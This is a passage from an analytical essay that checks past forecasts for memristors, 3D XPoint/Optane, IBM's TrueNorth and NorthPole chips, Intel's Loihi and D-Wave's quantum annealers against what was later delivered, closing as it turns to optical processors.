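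In mid-2014 Kirk Bresniker, the chief architect of HP's laboratories, told Scientific American that memristors needed more technical work. The magazine's article *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon* reported that HP and its partners were still looking for the right combination of elements and a suitable manufacturing process.

In April 2015, Hynix was sending HP silicon wafers that let researchers test memristors one at a time but could not be used in a computer. Dmitri Strukov, the lead author of the 2008 memristor paper, told MIT Technology Review that single memristors had switched trillions of times without failing, but that it was unclear whether large arrays would do as well. A one-gigabyte chip has about eight billion cells, so even if only one in a million were faulty, the chip would have about 8,000 bad cells. The good cells must also behave alike, because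 the chip applies the same voltages to all of them.

In November 2016 HPE again gave an economic explanation, saying that its partnership with Hynix had run into problems with funding and direction. Hynix had spent most of its investment budget on ordinary memory chips, leaving too little for memristors.

The record best supports the technical explanation that nobody could manufacture memristors reliably in large numbers. If the technology had been the easy part in 2012, HP should have had finished chips ready to launch by the end of 2013, but it had none in 2015. HP's agreement with Hynix was not exclusive, as LaPedus notes in *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor* (2010), so if any factory could make memristors, HP could have gone to one with no flash business to protect. In 2017 Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer* still named reliability in large numbers as the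 main problem.

Cost probably made the problem worse. Williams estimated that developing a device costs at least ten times as much as the research behind it, and commercialising it ten times as much again. Hynix had little reason to spend that much on a product that would compete with its own. A manufacturer with more to gain might have solved the reliability problem sooner.

### Memristive memory in 2026

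Memory that stores bits as resistance is on sale in 2026, but mostly in a far smaller role than HP had planned. Engineers usually call it resistive RAM, or ReRAM, a name HP and Hynix also used for their planned product. Panasonic began mass-producing microcontrollers with a small amount of ReRAM in 2013, the year HP had aimed for. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC now offer it as a replacement for the small blocks of flash that hold a microcontroller's program, but it has not displaced flash drives or DRAM.

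HP had promised a chip to compete with flash and a replacement for solid-state drives. A lenient judge might say that Panasonic fulfilled this forecast, but its microcontroller had only a few kilobytes of the new memory. Memristors have also been on sale for years. Electronics360's *Despite HP's Delays, Memristors are Now Available* (2016) describes a $220 chip from a startup called Knowm that contained eight of them. HP's audience would not have accepted either product as what the company had promised.

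### 3D XPoint and the missing factor of 100

Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint in July 2015. They said it was 1,000 times faster than flash, would survive 1,000 times as many writes and stored ten times as much data in a given space as DRAM. Higginbotham reported in *Intel and Micron team up to launch a new class of computer* (2015) that products would ship in 2016.

A 3D XPoint cell also stores a bit as a high or low resistance, but it does this by phase change, in which heat from a current switches a glassy material between an orderly and a disorderly arrangement of atoms. The cells sit where two layers of wires cross, so a controller can reach them individually. Flash has to organise data into fairly large blocks, which slows down small, scattered reads and writes.

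About a year after the announcement, both companies published figures for finished drives that were much lower than the original thousandfold claim. Tom's Hardware's *3D XPoint* collects these figures, which are the manufacturers' own specifications. The response time was at least 10 times better than that of flash. Intel now advertised four times the speed for random writes and three times the endurance. Micron advertised ten times as many operations a second, but only when few requests were waiting.

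Intel and Micron explained that the original speed figure described the raw memory material, not a drive. Amdahl's law shows how a factor of 1,000 can become a factor of 10. When a program reads from a flash drive, some of the delay comes from the flash cells and the rest from the drive's controller, the connection to the processor and the operating system. If the cells account for 90% of the delay, making them 1,000 times faster makes the drive respond only 9.9 times faster. The 90% is an assumption chosen to match the advertised result, but a small overhead is enough to explain the loss.

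Most of that overhead comes from using the memory as a storage drive, so Intel also put 3D XPoint into modules that plug into DRAM slots. A processor can read these directly, without going through file and drive software. Tom's Hardware put the delay of the memory itself in the hundreds of nanoseconds. A read from a flash drive takes very roughly 100 microseconds, so for the material alone, the original claim may have been off by no more than a factor of a few.

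Overhead cannot explain why the endurance advantage over flash fell from 1,000-fold to threefold, because a slow connection does not wear out memory cells. Tom's Hardware noted that Intel and Micron had offered no explanation beyond mentioning error correction. Part of the difference may come from the choice of flash for comparison, since the companies never said which generation they had in mind and flash drives vary widely. Micron rated its drives for 25 complete overwrites a day, about three times as many as most mid-range business drives of the time, but some flash drives built for heavy use had similar ratings.

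Another part may be how manufacturers write specifications. Over a five-year warranty, 25 overwrites a day is about 46,000 writes per cell. *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business* (Smith, 2022) puts the endurance of 3D XPoint in the millions of writes. If that is right, Micron promised buyers only a small part of the cells' actual endurance, as a cautious manufacturer might with a new material.

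The speed claim was roughly right for the memory material. Much of the press took it to describe the drives that people could buy, and for those it was too high by a factor of about 100.

### A missed date and a shrunken multiple

HP got the date wrong, and because it never finished a product, nobody knows whether the memristor's hundredfold advantage over flash would have survived in one. Intel and Micron were close on the date for 3D XPoint. Intel's first drives, branded Optane, went on sale in the spring of 2017, a few months late. But the two companies were wrong about how much the technology would improve on flash.

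To judge a predicted release date, it helps to ask what the company can already manufacture. Intel and Micron had moved 3D XPoint from a research line to a production factory by the time they announced it, whereas HP had only individual devices in 2010 and still had only those in 2015. When a company claims its device will be many times better than existing ones, it helps to ask exactly what was measured, because you can't infer much about a whole drive from a figure for a single memory cell.

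A company can release a product sooner by accepting a smaller gain in speed, or try to keep more of the gain and risk a delay. Intel reached the market quickly partly because it fitted the new memory into ordinary drives, but the memory lost most of its speed advantage there. HP's The Machine needed new memory, optical links and a new operating system together, which might have preserved more of the advantage but created many more possible causes of delay.

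### Why Optane failed anyway

Optane still had advantages, and Smith considered its drives exceptionally fast at small, scattered reads and writes. But according to Smith, it lost money for most or all of its life, including hundreds of millions of dollars in 2020. In July 2022 Intel announced that it was winding down the business and wrote off $559 million of unsold stock.

The main problem was price. 3D XPoint cost more per bit than flash throughout its life, so Optane drives were much more expensive than even fast flash drives. The memory modules cost about as much as DRAM and were slower. Customers who needed both large capacity and data that survived a power loss, such as operators of big databases, had a reason to buy them, but most others got better value from flash or DRAM. Flash had also improved. The Register's *Never-never chip tech Memristor shuffles closer to death row* (2016)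 pointed out that a faster way of connecting flash drives was already narrowing the gap that new memories were supposed to fill.

3D XPoint sold poorly because it was expensive, and it stayed expensive because memory becomes cheap only when factories make it in huge volumes. Micron abandoned its own 3D XPoint products and sold the only factory that made the chips. HP would have had the same problem with memristors. Williams said in 2008 that memristors would be cheaper than flash because they were easier to make, but neither HP nor Intel gave a price in its headline claims about how many times better its memory would be.

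Intel shifted its strategy from 3D XPoint to CXL, an industry standard for connecting extra memory of any type to a processor. CXL also lets several processors share a pool of memory, which is the part of The Machine that HPE managed to build, using ordinary DRAM.

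## Brain-inspired chips: IBM's forecast for 2019 and TrueNorth

IBM unveiled TrueNorth, its brain-inspired chip, in 2014. Samsung could make it from ordinary digital transistors on an existing production line, so IBM avoided the manufacturing problems that had held up HP's memristors. In manufacturing terms, TrueNorth was closer to Google's TPU than to a memristor. IBM delivered a bigger chip than it had promised, but its forecasts of what brain-inspired computing would achieve turned out much worse.

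### Why a chip that waits could save energy

In most neural networks every artificial neuron produces a number at every step, and the computer multiplies each number by a weight. A spiking neuron sends either a brief pulse, called a spike, or nothing. The simplest kind, the integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps a running total V:

new V = old V + sum of the weights of the inputs that have just spiked

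When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets V to zero. Suppose the threshold is 10, and inputs with weights 3, 4 and 5 spike one after another. The third spike takes V from 7 to 12, and the neuron fires. Inputs that don't spike add nothing to V, so the chip can ignore them. It also never has to multiply inputs by weights, because each input either spikes or doesn't.

How much energy this saves depends on how rarely the neurons fire. In a 2012 IBM simulation, they fired 8.1 times a second on average. At that rate, a chip that reacted only to spikes would update each connection about eight times a second, while a computer that updated every connection once a millisecond would do so 1,000 times a second, or about 123 times as often. The actual energy saving is smaller, because idle transistors still leak current and sending spikes one at a time is less efficient than moving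 numbers in bulk. If most of the neurons are active most of the time, there may be no saving.

### The "cat-scale" simulation

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. It had about 1 billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. On a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors, it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time (Modha, 2009). The simulation was meant to guide the design of a chip for SyNAPSE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

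The announcement forecast that in 2019 "a near real-time human-scale simulation may become possible" with a supercomputer that had 4 petabytes of memory and could do 10¹⁸ operations a second (1 exaflop/s). Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* stated the forecast more firmly, writing that Modha predicted the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019.

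The hardware figures follow from the team's largest run, which simulated 4.5% of the human cortex at 1/83 of real-time speed on a 0.5 petaflop/s machine. Dividing 0.5 by 0.045 and multiplying by 83 gives 922 petaflop/s, or just under 1 exaflop/s. Dividing the machine's 144 terabytes of memory by 0.045 gives 3.2 petabytes. The date came from extending the growth trend of the world's fastest supercomputers by ten years.

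### Markram's objection

Five days after the announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer and called it a hoax and a scam. Markram led Blue Brain, a rival project in Lausanne that also used an IBM Blue Gene computer. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, quotes him as writing that the simulation was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". He argued that anyone with a big enough computer can simulate a billion interacting points, but that this does not make the points a brain.

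According to Scientific American, the neurons in Modha's model consisted of a cell body with simplified spikes, while those in Markram's had branching fibres and ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals. Neither model had senses or could control movement, and the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than the behaviour of a cat.

IBM had conceded part of this before Markram wrote. The announcement said that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a thinking system. Modha defended the model as a research tool because signals spread through it much as they do in real brains. When the team announced a larger simulation in 2012, Modha said that it was not a biologically realistic model of the human brain and that the team had left out biological detail to meet engineering goals.

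Markram was right that the word "cat" promised too much, but his objection matters less for the 2019 forecast, which was mainly about size and speed. Markram himself said in 2009, of building a human brain, that "we can do it in 10 years". That forecast also failed. The Human Brain Project, a large European programme that grew out of his work, ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

### Scoring the 2019 forecast

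In 2012, IBM used Sequoia, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer, to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time.

| Part of the forecast | Required by 2019 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about 200 trillion synapses | 137 trillion in 2012 | nearly met, seven years early |
| Computing speed | 1 exaflop/s | 0.15 in 2019, 1.1 in 2022 | met late |
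| Memory | 4 petabytes | about 2.8 in 2019, over 4 in 2022 | met late |
| Simulation speed | real time | 1,542 times slower in 2012 | missed |

The 200 trillion comes from IBM's 2009 figures, in which 2 trillion synapses is 1% of human scale. Published estimates for the human brain range from 60 to 240 trillion, so on a low estimate the 2012 run already had at least as many synapses as a human brain. It had far more neurons than a brain, but each had only about 260 synapses, compared with about 5,000 in the cat-scale model.

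The forecast assumed that the fastest supercomputer's speed would grow about 1.9-fold a year. It actually grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2009 and 2019, so the fastest machine ended up with about a seventh of the required speed. The estimate of 1 exaflop/s was probably also too low. Sequoia had a peak speed of about 20 petaflop/s, so making the 2012 run 1,542 times faster with the same software would have taken about 31 exaflop/s.

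The simulations had also been getting slower as they grew. The team's mouse-scale and rat-scale models of 2006 and 2007 ran ten times slower than real time. Later models were slower partly because they used time steps a tenth as long, and partly because the team used each new supercomputer mainly to simulate more neurons.

In 2019 the closest simulation to human scale was probably a model of the cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. Japanese researchers simulated 68 billion neurons on the K computer, 578 times slower than real time. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs rather than brain-inspired chips, and was still slower than real time.

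A lenient judge might defend the forecast by reading "near real-time" loosely. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) used the phrase for the cat-scale simulation, which ran at least 83 times slower than real time. But IBM's announcement also said that running human-scale simulations "in real time" would take over 1 exaflop/s, so its readers would have expected a faster simulation than that.

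### TrueNorth: a chip delivered, a rack promised

TrueNorth had 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses, spread over 4,096 small cores. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, Modha (2014) wrote that IBM had committed to only 1,024 cores. Each core kept its synapses in memory next to its neurons, which reduced the energy needed to move data. The chip drew 70 milliwatts, far less than a phone's processor at full load. IBM and its partners demonstrated it by using it to detect cars and pedestrians in video.

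Modha suggested using the chip in phones, self-driving cars, robots and medical imaging. He also set a goal of putting 4,096 chips in one rack, with 4 billion neurons and 1 trillion synapses, drawing about 4 kilowatts. That is about 14 times the 287 watts the chips alone would draw. The difference presumably allows for circuit boards, communication and power supplies, so much of the chip's advantage would have disappeared in a complete system.

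eWeek reported that IBM's long-term goal was to fit 100 trillion synapses into less than two litres and run them on 1 kilowatt. At the planned rack's efficiency, that many synapses would need 400 kilowatts. This would still have been about 30,000 times less than the 12 gigawatts that Modha calculated for a supercomputer simulating such a network in real time. But that comparison strongly favours TrueNorth, because a general-purpose computer imitates a spiking chip inefficiently. A customer who wanted to recognise pedestrians would have compared TrueNorth with a GPU running an ordinary neural network.

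The planned rack never appeared. IBM had connected 16 chips by August 2014, and the largest system described in Modha (2019), *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*, had 64 chips and 64 million neurons, 1/64 of the goal. TrueNorth did not reach phones or cars, and IBM never sold it as a commercial product. Smaller companies, such as Australia's BrainChip, have since met a small part of the promise by selling spiking chips for low-power sensors.

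### What the sceptics got right

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was among the first to object. He had pioneered convolutional networks, the standard method of image recognition at the time. *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (2014) quotes emailed comments in which he said the chip seemed very limited and its pedestrian test "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". He doubted the approach would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors, but thought other special-purpose chips for neural networks might be useful.

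A year later, according to *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015), LeCun told an audience that spiking systems had not beaten any standard benchmark. The writer, who was there, replied that convolutional networks had gone two decades without beating one either.

IBM soon answered the complaint about accuracy by adapting convolutional networks, LeCun's kind of network, to run on TrueNorth. According to *Designing 'Neuromorphic' Hardware To Make Software Operate Optimally* (2017), the adapted networks matched the best systems at recognising images and speech. This suggests that the 2014 demonstration was weak partly because good software for the chip did not exist yet.

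The doubt about outpacing commercial processors held up better. TrueNorth could perform 46 billion synaptic operations a second per watt. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 can perform about 1.4 trillion ordinary operations a second per watt, or 30 times as many. This comparison understates TrueNorth's efficiency, because its figure includes only operations triggered by spikes. At 70 milliwatts it performed 3.2 billion of these a second, while updating every synapse every millisecond would have taken 256 billion, or 80 times as many. On a network with so few spikes, TrueNorth might still use a few times less energy than an H100 that did all the updates, but the H100 would use far less energy on a network with frequent spikes.

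Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, defended TrueNorth by comparing it to the first transistor and said it would need many generations of development, a prediction that no outcome within a decade could have contradicted. Steve Furber, who was building a more flexible brain-inspired computer in Manchester, said only that "time will tell" which design would suit which task, as PBS reported.

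### NorthPole gives up spikes

IBM in effect conceded LeCun's point with its next chip, NorthPole, which it presented in 2023. NorthPole keeps memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic, as TrueNorth did, but it runs ordinary neural networks and has no spiking neurons. Modha said in 2025 that the team was "driven not so much by neuroscience", according to an article he excerpted.

NorthPole's results are much more relevant to current AI. In *About Me*, Modha reports that NorthPole runs language models with 70 times the energy efficiency of leading GPUs at the same latency, or delay. The GPUs are one or two manufacturing generations newer. Part of NorthPole's advantage comes from requiring the same latency. One of the GPUs' main strengths is that they save energy by handling many requests together, but this makes each user wait longer, so they lose that strength when they have to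 answer as fast as NorthPole. A company that cares more about cost than speed would see a smaller gain, or none.

A prototype with 288 NorthPole cards draws 30 kilowatts and can run two sizes of language model, each with 28 users per copy:

| Model size | Copies running | Delay per token | Total tokens per second | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 18 | 1 ms | 504,000 | 17 |
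| 8 billion weights | 3 | 2.8 ms | 30,000 | 1 |

I calculated the last two columns from the others, assuming the full 30 kilowatts in both cases. The larger model is less than three times the size of the smaller one but produces only about one-seventeenth as many tokens per joule. One likely reason is that NorthPole keeps the model in the small memories on its chips, so a larger model has to be spread over many more cards. Leading language models are far larger than either.

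IBM calls the system a research prototype. NorthPole has over 100 users, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported flight tests of the IBM processor in June 2026, but there is no sign that IBM has put it on general sale. The project had received more than $225 million, mostly from the US military, by the time Modha left IBM in July 2026. He founded a startup in August.

### Intel's Loihi and Hala Point

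Intel continued to develop chips with spiking neurons. In 2020 it combined more than 750 of its Loihi chips into Pohoiki Springs, a system with 100 million neurons that drew less than 500 watts, according to Intel. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, uses the newer Loihi 2 chip and has 1.15 billion neurons, roughly as many as an owl's brain. It is also about the size of the 2009 cat-scale simulation, but it runs on chips designed to simulate neurons.

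Intel advertised Hala Point as having over 10 times the neurons and up to 12 times the performance of Pohoiki Springs. Pohoiki Springs was Intel's own previous system, so neither figure helps a buyer choose between Hala Point and a GPU. Intel's other headline figure, 15 trillion operations per second per watt, can be compared with a GPU, but according to eeNews Europe it assumes a network with only a tenth of the possible connections. If the figure includes the operations skipped for the missing connections, as such figures often do, the hardware performs about 1.5 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 can perform about 2.8 trillion per second per watt at 8-bit precision without skipping any.

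In 2021 Intel introduced Loihi 2 as a research chip and spoke of progress towards "commercial viability", I-Connect007 reported. In 2024, according to EEJournal, it still hoped for commercial products "over the coming years". By late 2026 Loihi 2 and Hala Point were still research systems, but Intel never set a deadline for a product, so its forecast cannot be scored as missed.

### The case for brain-inspired chips in 2026

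The best argument for spiking chips now is that they suit problems GPUs handle badly. Sandia National Laboratories used Loihi 2 to simulate the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Real brains have sparse, irregular connections with many loops, which conventional computers process inefficiently. This simulation also comes closer to meeting Markram's objection than the cat-scale one did, because its wiring comes from an actual animal, though it has less than a ten-thousandth as many neurons.

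A camera or sensor that has to react immediately on very little power is also a good match, because its input often doesn't change and it has no time to collect a batch of data. For language models, the evidence favours NorthPole's design, which puts memory next to the arithmetic units and doesn't use spikes, but mainly where speed matters more than model size.

*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new silicon architecture, possibly a brain-inspired one. That timetable would put the result between 2036 and 2041. Tan's benchmark is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a rack of AI chips draws thousands of times more. Modha made the same comparison in 2014, and attributed the brain's efficiency to both its architecture and its living tissue. A silicon chip can copy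 only the architecture, so the brain's 20 watts is not a good guide to how efficient such a chip could be.

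## Quantum annealing: the forecast that D-Wave would outperform every computer on Earth

IBM's TrueNorth had more cores than IBM had promised and still did not outperform GPUs. D-Wave, a Canadian company that has sold quantum annealers since 2011, had a much wider gap between the size of its machines and their usefulness. Its founder predicted that the number of qubits would double every year, and for a decade he was nearly right. An investor then used that trend to predict, wrongly, that a D-Wave machine would soon outperform all other computers put together.

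### How a quantum annealer looks for an answer

A D-Wave qubit is a tiny superconducting loop, cooled to about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero. Current can flow around it in either direction, and the two directions stand for the values +1 and −1 of a variable s. Until someone reads the qubit, it can be in a blend of both. The user sets the strength J of each connection between two qubits, which gives every arrangement of the qubits an energy:

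E = −(sum of J × s₁ × s₂ over all connected pairs)

A pair with a positive J has less energy when its two values match, and a pair with a negative J has less when they differ. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest total energy. Suppose three qubits are all connected and every J is −1. The three pairs can't all differ, because each qubit has only two possible values. The best arrangements have an energy of −1, and the two in which all the values match have an energy of 3. A network full of such conflicts is called a spin glass. With 500 qubits there are 2⁵⁰⁰ arrangements, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case.

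Programmers can translate many practical problems, such as planning delivery routes, into this form. Parts of machine learning also fit, because training a model means searching for the settings that give the smallest error. Google worked with D-Wave on recognising cars in images.

Simulated annealing, a standard method on conventional computers, starts from a random arrangement and flips one variable at a time. Early on it often accepts flips that raise the energy, which lets it climb out of a poor solution, and it gradually accepts fewer. A quantum annealer starts with a strong magnetic field that holds every qubit in an equal blend of both values, then weakens the field while strengthening the connections. Designers hope the qubits will "tunnel" through energy barriers that simulated annealing has to climb over. Neither method is sure to find the best answer, so users run each one many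 times.

### Rose's Law and the extrapolation

In 2003 Geordie Rose, a founder of D-Wave, had one working qubit. He predicted he would demonstrate two within six months, and the number would then double every year. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who invested in D-Wave that year and sat on its board, named this prediction Rose's Law, after Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about transistors.

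In October 2012 Jurvetson published a graph that extended the qubit trend to computing power. He asked readers to "suspend disbelief for a moment" and assume that D-Wave's early speed data would hold. Quantum computers would then pass conventional ones very soon. He wrote that a year after that, the D-Wave machine "outperforms all computers on Earth combined", and that after one more doubling "it outperforms the universe". He meant that it could solve certain problems that no conventional computer could, even one built from all the matter and energy in the universe.

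Jurvetson hedged more than those lines suggest. He described the machine as a special-purpose processor for optimisation and concluded only that such a future was "not impossible". He also identified the weak point, seeing more risk in "the relationship of qubit count to performance" than in the growth of qubit numbers. The early speed data compared D-Wave's machine with one search program on a gaming PC.

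A qubit count measures how much hardware went into a machine rather than its useful speed. Jurvetson linked the two with the idea that a quantum computer's power grows exponentially with its qubits. This has some basis, because a conventional computer may need 2^N numbers to describe the joint state of N entangled qubits (qubits that can't be fully described separately). For 512 qubits that is about 10¹⁵⁴ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

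But a conventional computer can solve the same optimisation problem without describing the qubits. On D-Wave's 512-qubit chip, each qubit had at most six neighbours. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, point out that a conventional program can use this sparse layout to find the best answer with certainty. Its running time grows exponentially with the network's treewidth, a measure of how tangled the connections are. That chip's treewidth is 33, and 2³³ is about 9 billion, which is within an ordinary computer's reach. With 2,048 qubits in the same layout, the treewidth would be 65, and a conventional computer would need a method that doesn't guarantee the best answer.

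### The qubits D-Wave delivered

The table compares D-Wave's largest processors with annual doubling from one qubit in 2003.

| Year | Qubits, approximately | Annual doubling | Share of forecast reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2011 | 128 | 256 | 50% |
| 2013 | 512 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 2015 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 24% |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 16,384 | 12% |
| 2020 | 5,000 | 131,072 | 4% |
| March 2025 | 5,000 | 4.2 million | 0.1% |

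The number of qubits in D-Wave's machines doubled about every 13 months until 2013, which is close to what Rose had predicted ten years earlier. It then doubled about every 25 months until 2020, when it stopped growing. A company description in Mammoth Times (2025) still called the 5,000-qubit machines the world's largest.

D-Wave's next model, Advantage2, has only about 4,400 qubits, but each connects to 20 others instead of 15. That was a sensible trade, because a problem with many connections may need several qubits to represent one variable. The qubit count therefore leaves out a lot, even as a measure of hardware.

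### Aaronson's doubts and D-Wave's replies

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, doubted that D-Wave's machines were truly quantum and that being quantum would make them fast. *Geordie Rose at MIT* (Aaronson, 2008) describes a meeting at which Rose conceded that D-Wave had no direct evidence of entanglement between even two qubits. Rose replied that the measurements were difficult and that a simple quantum model fitted the company's data better than a simple classical one. Aaronson added that a 1,024-qubit machine might not beat a conventional computer on any practical problem even if it met all its specifications, but he said that it might and that the experiment would be interesting.

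In 2011 D-Wave partly answered the first doubt with a *Nature* paper on quantum annealing in eight qubits. In *Quantum-Effect-Demonstrating Beef*, Aaronson welcomed it as the kind of experiment he had been asking for. The behaviour of the whole chip remained in dispute. In 2014 Umesh Vazirani and three co-authors showed that a simple classical model of interacting magnets closely matched the chip's results. Rose objected that the model ignored D-Wave's experiments on two to eight qubits. In Aaronson's *Umesh Vazirani responds to Geordie Rose*, Vazirani replied that entanglement on that scale had little bearing on whether the machine would be fast.

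### The 2014 speed test

Early speed results seemed to support Jurvetson's forecast. In May 2013 Catherine McGeoch of Amherst College, then a consultant to D-Wave, reported that its machine had solved one kind of problem in half a second. The best conventional software she tried took 30 minutes, or 3,600 times as long. Jurvetson took this as meeting the first milestone on his graph, competitive performance by 2013.

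Rønnow and colleagues then ran a more demanding test on a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits. They generated random spin glasses of increasing size, ran each at least 1,000 times and counted how often the machine found the best answer. If a single run succeeds with probability s, the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

R = log(0.01)/log(1 − s)

If each run succeeds with probability s, R runs all fail with probability (1 − s)^R. For a 99% chance of at least one success, that probability has to fall to 0.01. With s = 0.1, this takes 44 runs. Each run took 20 microseconds, so the machine would need about 0.9 milliseconds.

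Jurvetson's forecast could come true only if solution time grew much more slowly with problem size on D-Wave's machine than on conventional computers. Rønnow and colleagues found no sign of this when they considered all the problems together. Solution time grew exponentially with the square root of the number of qubits on both D-Wave's machine and conventional computers, and simulated annealing was gaining on D-Wave on the largest problems. They adjusted for the annealer working on all its variables at once, since a conventional chip with as much hardware could do the same.

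On individual problems with 503 qubits, D-Wave's machine was sometimes up to ten times faster than a conventional processor, but in many cases it was at least 100 times slower. These figures exclude the time needed to program the machine and read the answers, and including that time removed most of its remaining advantage. McGeoch's 3,600-fold speed advantage disappeared because she had run general-purpose software on one processor core, while Rønnow and colleagues ran specialised software on a whole processor.

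The test favoured D-Wave in that every problem matched the chip's wiring. Even so, Aaronson reported in *What happens when an unstoppable PR force hits an NP-hard problem?* that the machine did only slightly better than simulated annealing on the 10% of problems that suited it best. Rønnow and colleagues cautioned that noise or calibration errors might have hidden a speed-up, and that other kinds of problem might show one. For this reason, Katzgraber, Hamze and colleagues (2015) proposed harder test problems in *Seeking Quantum Speedup through Spin Glasses*, but still called conclusive evidence of a speed-up elusive.

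### Google's hundred-million-fold result

According to MIT News, Google researchers reported in December 2015 that their D-Wave machine was 100 million times faster than a comparable conventional algorithm. That algorithm was simulated annealing on a single processor core, and the test problems had tall, narrow energy barriers, which favour quantum tunnelling. The researchers acknowledged in their paper that other conventional programs could solve most problems with the D-Wave chip's layout about as fast as the machine itself, but predicted that these programs would become ineffective against the next generation of annealers.

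In 2017, D-Wave published a new speed comparison for its next chip, which had 2,000 qubits. A month later, Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas showed that the test problems were a disguised version of a much easier problem, pairing up points so that the links between them have the lowest total weight, which conventional computers can solve efficiently. Aaronson, in *Insert D-Wave Post Here*, had suggested waiting about a year for such a reply before taking the speed-up seriously.

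In his own notes, Jurvetson tracked qubit counts more closely than speed. In 2015 he wrote that the hardware curve "remains on track", although the latest doubling had taken two years instead of one. He wrote that performance per qubit was "catching up" and might lag the original prediction by a few years. He also celebrated Google's result as a 100-million-fold leap in computing power, without naming the algorithm used for comparison. In 2020 he marked the 5,000-qubit machine with a new graph and acknowledged that doubling had slowed to every two years. The graph showed only qubit counts, and he did not revisit the prediction that D-Wave would outperform every computer on Earth, which makes it easy to remember the forecast as a success.

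Jurvetson wrote in 2012 of the "next three years", so a fair deadline is the end of 2015. His forecast about speed missed by a wide margin, because by then no D-Wave machine had outperformed the best conventional software on even one ordinary computer across a general class of optimisation problems.

### The 2025 claim about magnets

D-Wave's strongest result came from *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2024), which used its annealers for a different task, simulating how magnetic materials behave as the field on them changes quickly. For this task, a conventional computer does have to keep track of the qubits' joint quantum state, so the exponential argument is stronger. The annealer also has an advantage because it is itself a programmable quantum magnet. When *Science* published the work in March 2025, D-Wave announced that matching its largest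 simulations would take the Frontier supercomputer nearly a million years.

That figure is based on a conventional method that treats the qubits as a chain and works poorly for two- and three-dimensional materials. Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, instead stored the quantum state as a network of small tables arranged like the material. Their errors were lower than the annealer's on two of the four kinds of lattice and about the same on a third. Tindall did many of the first calculations on a laptop, according to the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026).

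D-Wave (2026) replied that "overturns" was inaccurate because Tindall and colleagues had not attempted the fourth and most densely connected lattice, the largest three-dimensional cases on every lattice, or all of the original measurements. The objection to that word is fair, but it does not justify using a million years as a general estimate of the time conventional computers need.

In September 2026 Wiersema, a physicist who had also worked on D-Wave's paper, narrowed the gap further. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) reports simulations that came close to the annealer's accuracy on all four lattices at the sizes tested. They took hundreds of GPU hours, while the annealer takes seconds. The computation required also grows with the sixth power of the number of qubits, so doubling the qubits multiplies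 it by 64, and the largest cases remain out of reach. D-Wave may therefore still have an advantage on those cases, but this would not fulfil the 2012 forecast, which was about optimisation.

### Quantum hardware and AI at the end of 2026

Quantum hardware does essentially none of the computing for leading AI models, partly because it is too small. Advantage2 has 4,400 qubits with 20 connections each, or at most 44,000 adjustable connections in total, while a single large matrix in GPT-3 has about 600 million weights.

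Annealers have a small supporting role in AI. In July 2026 AT&T agreed to extend its use of D-Wave's technology, at first to supplement the AI agents that help it detect and manage network faults, according to Telecompaper's *AT&T deploys D-Wave's quantum annealing to accelerate agentic AI network operations*. The annealer handles optimisation tasks and does not run the AI models.

The strongest evidence so far for other quantum computers, which apply a programmed sequence of operations to their qubits, also comes from physics. In July 2026, IBM and the company Algorithmiq announced a quantum advantage in simulating a material. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that, according to the proof, a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer reads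 of its input than a classical computer only when the problem has special structure. The proof concerns reads, not running time, so it does not rule out faster annealers, but it is further evidence against expecting exponential gains on every kind of problem.

Rose also predicted that quantum computers would help create AI by 2029, according to Danaylov's *Geordie Rose* (2013). That deadline is three years away, but AI running on ordinary digital chips can already write software and prove theorems.

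## Optical processors: Optalysys, Luminous and Lightmatter

D-Wave kept selling the kind of machine it had set out to build, but Optalysys, Luminous and Lightmatter, which were founded between 2013 and 2018 to calculate with light, changed their plans. By 2025 Optalysys was selling servers built from ordinary digital chips, and the other two had turned to using light to carry data between chips.

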